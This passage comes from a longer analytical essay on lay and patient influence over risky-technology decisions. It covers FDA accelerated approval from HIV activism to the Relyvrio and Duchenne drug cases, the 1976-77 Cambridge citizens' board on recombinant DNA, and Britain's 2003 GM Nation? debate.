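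The opponents had good reasons. Activists from the rural South told Kessler they lived a day's journey from the nearest doctor willing to prescribe experimental drugs. Any doctor can prescribe an approved drug. Parallel track did little for people without a private doctor, and 85% of those who received d4T before its approval were white. Harrington also appealed to the interests of poorer patients, but reached the opposite conclusion. He thought the most vocal advocates of access were patients who already had excellent health care, and that most people with HIV wanted to know whether an expensive and toxic drug was worth taking at all.

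More than 200 people attended the FDA's two-day public hearing in September, and nearly fifty spoke. Harrington remembered a "circus" at which scores of activists vilified TAG, while Kessler described a discussion in which nearly everyone supported early access and asked how to get answers as well. TAG said it did not want to abolish accelerated approval and offered four conditions for supporting it, which Harrington (1995) later listed. Trials that counted illness and death had to be well under way and likely to give an answer, CD4 counts and virus levels had to have improved, the drug had to look acceptably safe, and the company had to run an early-access programme. In November 1995 TAG judged that Roche had substantially met these conditions and backed accelerated approval for saquinavir.

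### What the campaign can take credit for

Harrington claimed that Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000 in response to TAG's demands, and that Abbott tested its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, in a trial TAG had designed. The Abbott trial compared ritonavir with a placebo while patients took whichever older drugs they liked. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had cut the risk of death in people with advanced AIDS by 50% over six months. The FDA gave ritonavir full approval almost at once.

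Harrington was judging his own campaign, so his claims need some care. In its November 1995 statement to the FDA, TAG put the larger Roche trial at about 3,200 participants, which supports the size but cannot show why Roche chose it. A drug that halves deaths, as ritonavir did, would probably have shown its benefit in many kinds of trial, and some critics of large trials had argued in 1994 that small ones would be enough once better drugs arrived. But any such trial would still have had to count deaths. Merck, which Harrington found the least receptive of the three companies, had only surrogate data when the FDA gave its drug accelerated approval a few weeks later. If his account is accurate, that contrast is decent evidence that TAG changed what people knew about ritonavir.

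His account leaves out the harm that caution may have caused. In May 1996 Roche reported that saquinavir, taken with an older drug, prolonged the lives of patients with advanced disease. Some people might therefore have lived longer if the FDA had approved it in 1994. Nobody can say how many, partly because the companies had so little of these drugs to give out.

Roche allocated places in its early-access programme by lottery, so it could have learned whether the drug kept people alive by following both those who won places and those who did not. Harrington complained that Roche collected no data to compare the two groups.

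### The record since 1992

Most use of accelerated approval has had little to do with HIV. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the US health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of these had at least one trial past its original completion date. For four of the 35, the delay was between five and twelve years. The government's health programmes spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with late trials.

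Half of the approvals had become full ones, in a median of 3.2 years, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. That median excludes drugs still waiting for a result, so it understates how long the process took. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reported that 54% of 177 follow-up trials for approvals between 2012 and mid-2021 missed their due date, including trials that had finished late.

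But accelerated approval also got good drugs to many patients early. These include imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia, and pembrolizumab, which its maker says reached patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022. That is an average of about three and a half months each, though some patients no doubt gained years and many gained nothing. Another study found that 17% of the Medicare patients who took a cancer drug under accelerated approval took one that later came off the market. Even among cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth, and later converted to full approval, a third had shown no improvement in survival or quality of life.

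Congress changed the law in late 2022, after a furious dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it can withdraw a drug faster. Companies must report on their trials every six months instead of once a year. The requirement that a trial be under way is very close to the first condition TAG set in 1994, 28 years earlier. Kessler also said in 1994 that the FDA could do better at making sure such trials had started.

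The FDA appears to be withdrawing or confirming accelerated approvals faster. It took 30 months to remove Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, when its maker contested the decision, but only seven months to remove a myeloma drug under the new powers. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, though the increase began before the law changed, so the law cannot explain all of it. The average time from accelerated to full approval of cancer drugs also fell, from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Some of that fall may be only apparent, because the average leaves out recent drugs that are still awaiting full approval. The FDA still makes exceptions. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to elamipretide, for a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, although the company was not due to start enrolling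 patients in its confirmatory trial until early 2026.

### Duchenne muscular dystrophy

These totals include drugs with and without patient campaigns behind them, so individual cases better show what campaigners changed. In one case, families campaigned for eteplirsen, a drug made by Sarepta for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this genetic disease lack dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Most stop walking by their early teens, and their lungs and hearts later fail. Eteplirsen makes the body produce a shortened form of dystrophin.

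Key FDA staff thought eteplirsen would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level for a benefit to be reasonably likely. In the trials, dystrophin stayed below 1%, and the boys did no better on a six-minute walking test. The FDA still gave the drug accelerated approval in September 2016, after a sharp internal disagreement that Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe. DataLookout's trial tracker entry, *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*, lists the confirmatory trial's completion date as 7 September 2026, ten years after the approval, and Sarepta sold the drug throughout that time.

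Evidence on two sister drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, came sooner and was disappointing. NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026) reports that researchers gave 228 boys one of the drugs or a placebo for 96 weeks and timed them climbing four steps. The treated boys did better by 0.06 steps per second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their dystrophin, the surrogate measure, rose without a clear benefit to them. Sarepta blames doses that patients missed during the COVID-19 pandemic and says the drugs look better when it leaves out about 23 of the boys, but an analysis that a company chooses after seeing a bad result is weak evidence. The FDA is due to decide on full approval by 28 February 2027.

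Parents have argued that trials sometimes measure the wrong thing. Boys on Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy, did 0.65 points better than boys on placebo on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they also got up from the floor faster, and families said this mattered in daily life. The FDA agreed and gave full approval for boys who could still walk. This was a reasonable use of lay knowledge, because parents know better than a statistician how much standing up unaided matters to a child, although they are no better at judging whether the drug caused the improvement. The researchers had not designed the trial to test that measure. Several patients later died of liver failure. When the FDA abruptly told Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency again allowed treatment of patients who could walk.

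### Relyvrio

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerves that control movement and is usually fatal within a few years. In a trial of 137 patients, Amylyx's drug Relyvrio seemed to slow their decline by about a quarter. The FDA at first told Amylyx to finish a larger trial before applying. According to BioCentury, the agency relented under intense criticism from patients.

Patients then helped to change the advisory vote on Relyvrio. In March 2022 the FDA's panel of outside advisers voted 6 to 4 against the drug. The agency called the panel back in September to reconsider what Alzforum described as essentially the same data, and this time it voted 7 to 2 in favour. The Hospitalist reported that two members who changed their minds cited more than 1,300 public comments, testimony from patients and doctors, a new analysis by the company, and its promise to withdraw the drug if the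 larger trial failed. The FDA gave the drug full rather than accelerated approval that month, although its own scientists had written two negative reviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ALS drug wins FDA approval despite questions* (2022).

Results from the larger trial, released in March 2024, showed that Relyvrio did no better than a placebo among 664 patients. McCaffrey's *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS* notes that the measures of muscle function and quality of life also showed no benefit. Amylyx withdrew the drug in April, as it had promised. The company had charged $158,000 a year for the drug and sold more than $380 million worth in 2023.

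Patients got the decision they wanted when the FDA approved Relyvrio, but the drug did not work. A larger trial was already running at the time, so the answer came in about 18 months, compared with ten years for eteplirsen.

### Whether patients should be free to accept the uncertainty

The ALS Association (2024) stood by its campaign after the trial failed. It argued that approving a useless drug would at worst have meant people took something harmless, while holding back a drug that worked would have denied them a life-extending treatment for two years, longer than many of them had to live. The Association said its members had understood the risk and told the FDA they would take it.

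Critics say that patients and insurers pay for drugs that don't work, and that each weak approval makes it easier for the next company to submit weak data. In *FDA approves first ALS drug in 5 years after pleas from patients* (Anchorage Daily News, 2022), Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research think tank, asked, "How many ineffective ALS drugs do we need?" The ALS specialist Jinsy Andrews disagreed and planned to prescribe the new drug, Relyvrio, as soon as she could.

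The Association's argument holds only if the drug is safe and a trial will soon show whether it works. Relyvrio met both conditions. Elevidys turned out to carry a risk of death, and families of patients on eteplirsen waited a decade for a trial to finish. One patient representative told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that late confirmatory trials can feel "like a broken promise".

The patients who testify at a hearing are mostly people who would take the drug now. Many of those who will need to know in five years whether it works cannot testify because they have not yet fallen ill. Some of the people behind TAG's letter had HIV themselves, yet they asked the FDA to make them wait for better evidence.

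## The Cambridge citizens' board on recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard University was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for work on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The work could put residents at risk, and biologists disagreed about what would happen if bacteria altered in this way escaped. The city suspended the riskiest experiments and asked a board of residents, none of whom did biological research, whether those experiments were safe to allow.

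### Asilomar and the four containment levels

Scientists were the first to raise concerns about recombinant DNA. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack worried that the hybrid could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg gave up the experiment. In 1974 leading molecular biologists agreed to postpone the experiments that worried them most. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on terms for resuming work (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

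Fredrickson was then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which turned those terms into guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines matched each kind of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment. P1 required almost nothing beyond ordinary laboratory practice. P3 required controlled access and lower air pressure in the room, or at least in the work cabinets, so that air would leak in rather than out. P4 added airlocks, showers, a change of clothes, and treatment of waste and air. The guidelines also called for biological containment, the use of microbes that would die outside the laboratory. The grade that mattered most in Cambridge was EK2, a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survived elsewhere.

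The NIH guidelines were binding only on NIH-funded researchers. Most members of the panel that wrote them were already using the technique or planning to, and the NIH was paying for the research it regulated. Jonathan King, a biochemist who opposed the Harvard laboratory, compared this to letting the tobacco industry write guidelines on tobacco safety.

### How a building plan reached the city council

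In February 1976 Harvard advertised a public meeting in the classifieds of a local newspaper. The notice said the university would "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, traces how the plan for a P3 laboratory became public anyway, largely because some Harvard biologists objected to it. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building could catch an infection, and Carroll Williams said he would move his office if the laboratory went ahead. Worried scientists invited city councillor Barbara Ackermann to watch a university committee discuss the plan. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

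On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary noticed the story, and it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. After talking to Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate, Vellucci called a public hearing. He warned of Frankenstein's monster, and later told an interviewer he had done so to get press coverage: "I played Frankenstein to the high heavens."

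Vellucci told the witnesses to avoid jargon and asked them whether they could guarantee zero risk. But scientists did most of the arguing on both sides. Science for the People complained that Harvard's representatives had drawn up the list of speakers, including those against the laboratory. In Cumbria, ecologists who disagreed with the official advice warned the government without effect. The Harvard dissenters could also take their case to a city council that had its own grievances against the university.

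On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Later accounts often give six months, and some say the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work. The council extended it by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports, and then by another thirty days in January 1977, so it lasted about seven months. It did not cover lower-level work, and Science for the People objected at the time that this work might be just as dangerous.

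### The board and its powers

Cambridge set up its Experimentation Review Board in August 1976, and the city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research and a few neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists. He rejected that too, reasoning that the council faced the problem only because scientists disagreed about the hazards. He doubted that he could find well-informed scientists who had not already taken a view, and he did not want to leave control of the experiments to scientists with an interest in doing them.

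He chose residents from different parts of the city, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. One member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, so the board was not entirely lay. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was sympathetic to Science for the People, and some reviewers called his later history of the controversy biased.

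Sources differ on whether the board had seven, eight or nine members. Sullivan appointed nine, with the city's health commissioner in the chair. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the commissioner then gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Hayes took over as chairman, and the board was left with eight voting members, four men and four women. The figure of seven comes from an anniversary article by Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site, and is probably a mistake.

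Sullivan asked the board to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire scientific consultants with his approval, and it could request plans of the laboratories and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It could only advise and could not force anyone to answer, but the universities had good reason to cooperate because they were waiting for the council to end the moratorium.

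The board's question was narrow. Science for the People also wanted to discuss who would profit from genetic engineering and what they would use it for. The board agreed that these issues were important but said they were outside its charge. Wynne complained of experts who define a dispute as being only about risk. In Cambridge, a city official defined the dispute this way, and the lay members accepted it.

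### What the board found and what the city enacted

The board met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including NIH officials, laboratory technicians, and prominent supporters and opponents of the research. It then deliberated for 25 hours. On 5 January 1977 it unanimously told the council that P3 research could go ahead under conditions somewhat stricter than the NIH's. Wald opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who headed Harvard's biochemistry department, supported it. Both said the board had impressed them, according to *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*. Their agreement is better evidence of the board's competence than praise from one side would have been.

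On 7 February Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted with the other eight councillors for the board's conditions. He also filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, regardless of who funded their research. It banned any experiment that needed more containment than P3 with EK2, which ruled out P4 work, and it also added rules of its own.

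| Subject | What Cambridge added to the federal guidelines |
|---|---|
| Weakened bacteria | EK2 strains in every P3 experiment |
| Training | A safety manual and compulsory training for all laboratory staff |
| Universities' safety committees | Places for technicians and for at least one outside resident approved by the city's health board |
| Workers' health | Monitoring of workers' gut bacteria where possible, and a full investigation of unusual illnesses |
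| Bacterial strains | Tests for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics |
| City oversight | A Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every proposal and visit laboratories |
| Penalties | $200 a day, and possible closure of the laboratory |

Hayes said that the board had taken its extra safeguards from other groups' reports. The EK2 rule came from a University of Michigan study, and he said that Michigan's regents had applied it to P3 and P4 work, though Meselson thought that no other NIH-funded site used it. If Hayes was right, Michigan reached the same rule after review by faculty committees, without a citizens' board. The Cambridge board's own contribution was to decide which precautions were worth the trouble. Hayes defended the EK2 rule as one more safeguard "at not much trouble to the researcher".

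Laboratory workers may have contributed more to the rules on training and seats for technicians. In the spring of 1976, Science for the People's MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to poor training, a lack of clean places to eat and the absence of any system for enforcing safe practice. Technicians then testified before the board. The rules closely match these complaints, but this does not prove that the board based the rules on them.

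### What the rules cost researchers

The moratorium had little effect on Harvard because its P3 laboratory would not be ready until June 1977. MIT's laboratories had been ready since late December, so its work was delayed by about six weeks. The ordinance was a bigger obstacle. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that it forbade research that the NIH allowed, writing, "We need to be cloning now." Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared that the rules would delay him and did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory.

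Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, acknowledged that many biologists felt "severely handicapped" against rivals elsewhere, but he was unmoved. He thought that if researchers lacked organisms safe enough to work with, they had a reason to create some.

The board deliberately left such costs out of its deliberations. Its report treated this as an advantage of lay members, who did not worry about universities losing grants or scientists. Ignoring costs does make a board more independent, but it also leaves the board unable to tell whether a precaution is worth having. The city's own expense was modest. Vellucci put the new committee's running costs at $11,000 to $24,000 a year, and councillors argued over whether the universities should pay their own regulator.

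Harvard finished its laboratory but never used it for P3 experiments. By then the NIH had relaxed its guidelines, and the researchers could do the work in an ordinary laboratory. The Cambridge ordinance allowed this because it followed the NIH's amendments, as long as the city's committee approved any experiment that moved to a lower containment level.

### Biogen and the Genetics Institute

Companies arrived a few years later. Biogen, founded in Geneva in 1978 by scientists from several countries, began looking for a US site in January 1980. One investor warned that the Cambridge committee would limit what the company could do there. But Biogen's American advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT. An executive who looked at nearby cities found no suitable site in Somerville and uneasy officials in Malden. He concluded that Cambridge was stricter but had already been through its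 dispute, while the surrounding towns were still uncertain.

When Biogen wrote to the city, officials discovered that they had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules in 1978. The biohazards committee had also lost so many members that it could no longer function. Biogen helped draw up new rules that covered manufacturing as well as research. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it refused to reapply for its permit every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building.

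Residents worried about what Biogen would put down its drains, and their questions led to a practical safeguard. The reconvened review board found that century-old wooden sewers, notorious for leaking into basements, served many buildings near the East Cambridge site. Specialists in bacteria had no particular reason to know this. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it. The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against.

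The Genetics Institute, a company founded by Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist behind the P3 laboratory, first sought a site in Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. Ptashne told residents he was willing to swallow anything the company made. About 200 people came to discuss the plan in early 1981, and an alderman asked how Somerville was supposed to feel about work that had frightened scientists five years earlier. The city refused a permit and considered a ban, so the company left. Boston had no rules either, and the company chose a site there near Mission Hill, where residents were already fighting a hospital power plant. Hundreds came to hearings, and the city passed an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The company opened its laboratory but had no room there for a factory, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

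By then Vellucci had changed his mind. He told the company's chief executive privately that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city for its jobs and taxes. Other Massachusetts towns followed Cambridge, and Scheffler counts ninety local rules by 2024. The state's biotechnology trade group promoted many of these rules. It offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and in 2009 it began rating towns from bronze to platinum on how ready they were for biotechnology companies. In *Proposed biosafety ordinance would improve economic opportunity in Lynn*, Boncore (2022) argued for local regulation mainly as a way to attract employers.

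### Whether the rules made anyone safer

The evidence that Cambridge's rules improved safety is weak. Within a few years most biologists had concluded that the early fears were exaggerated. The *E. coli* strain that most laboratories used cannot settle in a healthy human gut, and adding a piece of foreign DNA does not make it cause disease. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else. Most laboratories elsewhere followed only the NIH guidelines, and nobody has been able to show that Cambridge's extra rules prevented any illness. The rules also lapsed by accident from 1978, apparently without anyone noticing until Biogen wrote, and no known harm followed.

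The rules did not prevent mistakes either. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the organism was not dangerous, but its president took water samples from nearby sewers and answered to city officials.

Judging the board in hindsight is a little unfair, though, because in 1976 it had to decide while well-qualified biologists disagreed. Krimsky noted that many assurances of safety relied more on analogy and theory than on measurements. In that position, it was reasonable to spend a modest amount on precautions that could be dropped later, even if they turned out to be unnecessary. Some of them, such as staff training and keeping out rats and insects, are good practice in any laboratory, although there are no figures on whether they reduced ordinary infections.

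The board may also have worried about the wrong danger. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and former student of Gilbert's, told *The Harvard Crimson* that people had debated almost only accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Sullivan's question about public health could have covered sabotage, but the resulting ordinance dealt with training, containment and illness among workers.

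### Whether the rules helped the industry

City officials present regulation as one reason for Cambridge's success in biotechnology. Some 130 companies now hold city permits for biological research, and Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that its oversight helped attract Biogen. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) adds that residents feel protected, and that recent disputes over laboratories have been about nuisance and housing, whereas fear has driven debates in outlying towns. These are the regulator's views of its own work. Biogen's internal papers are more convincing because its executives were not trying to please the city when they wrote them.

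Those papers still put closeness to Harvard and MIT first. Biotechnology also flourished around San Francisco, where Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, picked an industrial suburb partly to avoid demands for regulation. In 1982 *The New York Times* attributed California's faster growth to its looser rules. So a city did not need an ordinance like Cambridge's to attract the industry.

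Somerville and parts of Boston are a more informative comparison with Cambridge, because they were also close to the universities. The Genetics Institute lost one site there and was delayed at another while officials decided what the rules should be. In Cambridge, banks financing laboratories and landlords considering leases asked the city's committee for proof that a company had been through the approval process. Settled rules therefore helped some companies, at least compared with having the rules decided after they had chosen a site.

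But the comparison covers only two companies, and the controversy itself created part of the problem that the rules solved. Somerville residents were frightened in 1981 partly because they had heard scientists and politicians argue about the danger since 1975. Without that public fight, companies might not have needed protection from another one. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds of companies still worried that local regulation would be an obstacle. There is good evidence that the ordinance did not stop the industry and that it gave Cambridge an advantage over its neighbours. The evidence is much weaker on whether greater Boston ended up with more biotechnology than it would have without the dispute.

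### How much the city's legal power explains

Massachusetts towns have long had broad powers to prevent nuisances and "causes of sickness". In 1976 nobody had tested whether these powers covered laboratory research, but James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Paul Berg feared a total ban and wrote to Vellucci. The state's highest court confirmed the power only in the mid-1980s, when it rejected a challenge by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to a local ban on toxic chemicals that the firm was studying for the US Department of Defense. The court ruled that federal law did not override stricter local health rules and that a health authority did not have to give its reasons.

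The city's power had practical limits. Ackermann, who steered the 1977 ordinance through the council, said that the city could not stop the research because scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. A start-up could move more easily than a university, which, like a data centre, is hard to relocate once built. Harvard also needed the city's permission for construction, whatever happened to recombinant DNA.

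In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, Leber (2025) argues that historians and activists have turned Cambridge into a myth of public participation. His history draws on criticisms published in 1979 by Rae Goodell, who had interviewed many of the participants. The criticisms are that Harvard was already close to approving the laboratory when the hearings began, scientists dominated both sides, the board lacked the expertise to assess the risk, and Cambridge had often used citizens' committees before. Most of these criticisms are fair, and Harvard did get its laboratory. But Baltimore's complaint shows that the ordinance stopped research that the NIH would have allowed.

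The city's legal power explains why the universities had to pay attention, but not what the city decided. Somerville used the same kind of power without a citizens' board and drove a company away. The Cambridge council could have passed Vellucci's ban, or let the moratorium expire and relied on the NIH guidelines alone. It had split 5 to 4 in July, but in February all nine members voted for a set of conditions that the board had given them. Tempers might have cooled in seven months anyway, but the councillors adopted the board's recommendations almost in full, and they had no other obvious source for such conditions.

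The board also recommended that the federal government extend the NIH guidelines to industry, create a national register of people who worked with recombinant DNA, and fund monitoring of their health. It based these proposals on the same evidence as its local ones, but no federal authority had asked for its advice. Congress debated more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978 but could not agree on any.

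## Public debates and citizen panels on genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003 the British government invited the public to join a debate, called GM Nation?, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. More than 36,000 people sent back a form, and most opposed the crops. Whereas the Cambridge board had advised a city council that could forbid the experiments, the organisers of GM Nation? reported to ministers who had promised only to take the findings into account and who shared the legal power to decide with the rest of the European Union.

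### How the debate came about

Pressure groups had persuaded supermarkets to drop GM food five years earlier, in 1998, according to *The origins of the debate*, a chapter by the researchers who later evaluated the exercise. Marks & Spencer removed GM ingredients from all its food, and the Iceland chain made their absence a selling point. Mad cow disease had already damaged public trust in official assurances about food.

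In the same year, English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, asked for a three-year halt to commercial planting. The crops closest to market tolerated weedkillers that kill most other plants, so spraying might leave little in the fields for insects and birds to eat. Industry agreed to wait while scientists ran farm-scale trials comparing wildlife in fields of GM and conventional beet, maize and oilseed rape.

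The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body set up by the government in 2000 whose members included critics of GM crops, proposed the national debate. Joss (2005), in *Between Policy and Politics*, reports that the organisers asked for £1 million and got £250,000. The commission had wanted participants to see the results of the farm-scale trials, but ministers insisted that the debate finish first. Malcolm Grant, who chaired both the commission and the debate's steering board, complained on the radio and in the newspapers. The government then doubled the budget and extended the deadline to July 2003, which was still too early for the trial results. The steering board also included the director of a campaign to freeze GM farming and the chair of a biotechnology trade association.

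Ministers commissioned two expert reviews to run alongside the debate. A panel led by the government's chief scientific adviser reviewed the science and found no verified harm after people and animals had eaten GM products for seven years. It saw no scientific case for banning all GM crops, and considered their effect on farmland wildlife the most important environmental question. The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit reviewed the economics and found that existing GM crops offered British farmers only small benefits, though later ones might offer more. Both reports came out in July, as the debate was ending.

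### Six weeks of meetings

Lay people helped set the agenda. In autumn 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of about twenty people each, eight with members of the public and one with campaigners from both sides. They turned the concerns raised into thirteen questions for a feedback form.

The public meetings ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. There were six regional events, about forty that county councils arranged, and some 630 local ones that anyone could organise. Estimates of total attendance range from 8,000 to 20,000. Grant told the Open University's *GM*, a teaching programme, that sitting around tables forced people to confront each other's views and justify their own. Karly Graham, a housewife and GM activist, thought the event laughably amateur and remembered a cartoonist who was supposed to capture the essence of the discussion but failed to.

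Because open meetings attract people who already care about the issue, the organisers also recruited 77 people for ten private discussion groups and screened out anyone deeply involved in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members read about GM crops in between. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the organisers hoped to learn whether a "silent majority" thought differently from the people who came to the open meetings.

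*Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), on the website of the campaign group GMWatch, reproduces the official analysis of the 36,557 forms. In a sample of the written answers, 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. The recruited groups were less certain and more willing to believe that GM technology could help medicine and poor countries. They wanted delay and more testing, while many of the people who filled in forms wanted a ban. After two weeks of reading, the groups were more worried about most of the risks. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, noted that much of what they read came second-hand from interested parties.

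### Self-selection and the comparison survey

The biotechnology industry said that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. Grant rejected this. His board had checked 200 of the written answers for copied wording and found only three people who had sent in the same list. But self-selection can badly skew a result even without orchestration, because when people decide for themselves whether to take part, those with strong views do so more often.

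Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 3,600 oppose GM food. If one in ten opponents and one in a hundred of the other adults return a form, the organisers will receive 360 forms from opponents and 64 from everyone else. Opponents will make up 85% of the returns, although they are 36% of the town's adults. Collecting more forms doesn't help if opponents remain ten times as likely to respond. Fewer than one British adult in a thousand returned a form in 2003, so response rates could easily have differed this much.

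An independent team from the University of East Anglia, Cardiff University and the Institute of Food Research evaluated the debate. According to the UK Data Service's *UEA-MORI Genetically-modified (GM) Food Survey, 2003*, they observed the planning, attended public and closed meetings, questioned participants and followed the press coverage. They also hired the polling company MORI to interview 1,363 people at home between 19 July and 12 September, a sample chosen to match the British population. The survey results, reported in MORI's *GM Food*, differ sharply from the forms on some questions and hardly at all on others.

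| Subject | Forms returned in the debate | MORI's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Overall position | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% did neither |
| Personal reaction to GM food | 86% unhappy to eat it, 8% happy | 40% found it unacceptable, 27% acceptable |
| Whether too little is known about long-term effects on health | 93% agreed | 85% agreed |

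The wording of the questions differed, so the gaps are only approximate. The forms were a fairly accurate measure of how many people were worried, but a poor measure of how many had made up their minds. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, concluded that British opinion was fragmented, with a great deal of ambivalence alongside outright opposition. Not all of the 39% were about to choose a side, and another 11% gave no opinion.

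The steering board had reported that the more people engaged with GM issues, the more hostile they became. MORI, however, found that opposition fell nationally, from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate. Both findings could be true, since so few people engaged, but the board's evidence for the first was thin. Two critics, Campbell and Townsend, wrote to *Nature* to dispute its use of the recruited groups as a check on the open meetings, and the organisers then played down that claim. The groups were more useful for seeing how people's views changed as they read, which a survey can't show. In MORI's sample, 60% said they were not well informed about GM food, so the interviewers were largely collecting first reactions.

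The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee blamed the government for the debate's narrow reach. *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), its report, called the debate "an opportunity missed". The committee thought that ministers had provided too little money and set "an absurdly tight deadline", so that information arrived late and few people without settled views took part. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, went further and told the Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". The public seems to have liked the idea of such a debate more than the way this one was run. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) reports that 77% of MORI's sample thought such debates would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies.

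### What the government decided in 2004

On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the decision to the House of Commons. She opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU under the spraying regime tested in the trials (Hansard, 2004). She agreed in principle to one GM maize, a cattle feed called Chardon LL. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and its makers would have to monitor weedkiller use and supply new evidence when the EU licence expired in October 2006.

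For beet and oilseed rape, the trial results and the public debate both weighed against planting, so the decision does not show whether the debate had any influence. For maize they conflicted. Most participants wanted no early planting of any GM crop, but the trials had found GM maize better for wildlife than the conventional maize grown beside it, and the government followed the trials. When John Whittingdale, the Conservative spokesman, asked what the point of the debate had been, Beckett correctly replied that nobody had intended a referendum, as the commission had said from the start. Whittingdale also told her that 90% of "the public" had opposed GM crops, treating the participants as representative, a mistake the evaluators' survey should have prevented. Industry could make the opposite mistake and dismiss every concern in the forms because the numbers were unrepresentative.

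European law limited how far ministers could act on public opinion. The EU had licensed the maize in the 1990s, and member states decided collectively on each new crop. McCarthy reported in September 2003 that Britain could override an EU approval only with new evidence of harm to health or the environment. The farm-scale trials could supply such evidence, but thousands of people's distrust of multinational companies did not qualify, however well founded.

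The debate may have helped shape the conditions. Beckett said people wanted strong regulation, clear labels and rules to keep GM and ordinary crops apart. She promised a compulsory code of practice for GM farmers and consultation on a compensation scheme funded by the GM industry. But the advisory commission had separately recommended such a code, and EU labelling rules already applied, so it is hard to attribute any measure to the debate alone.

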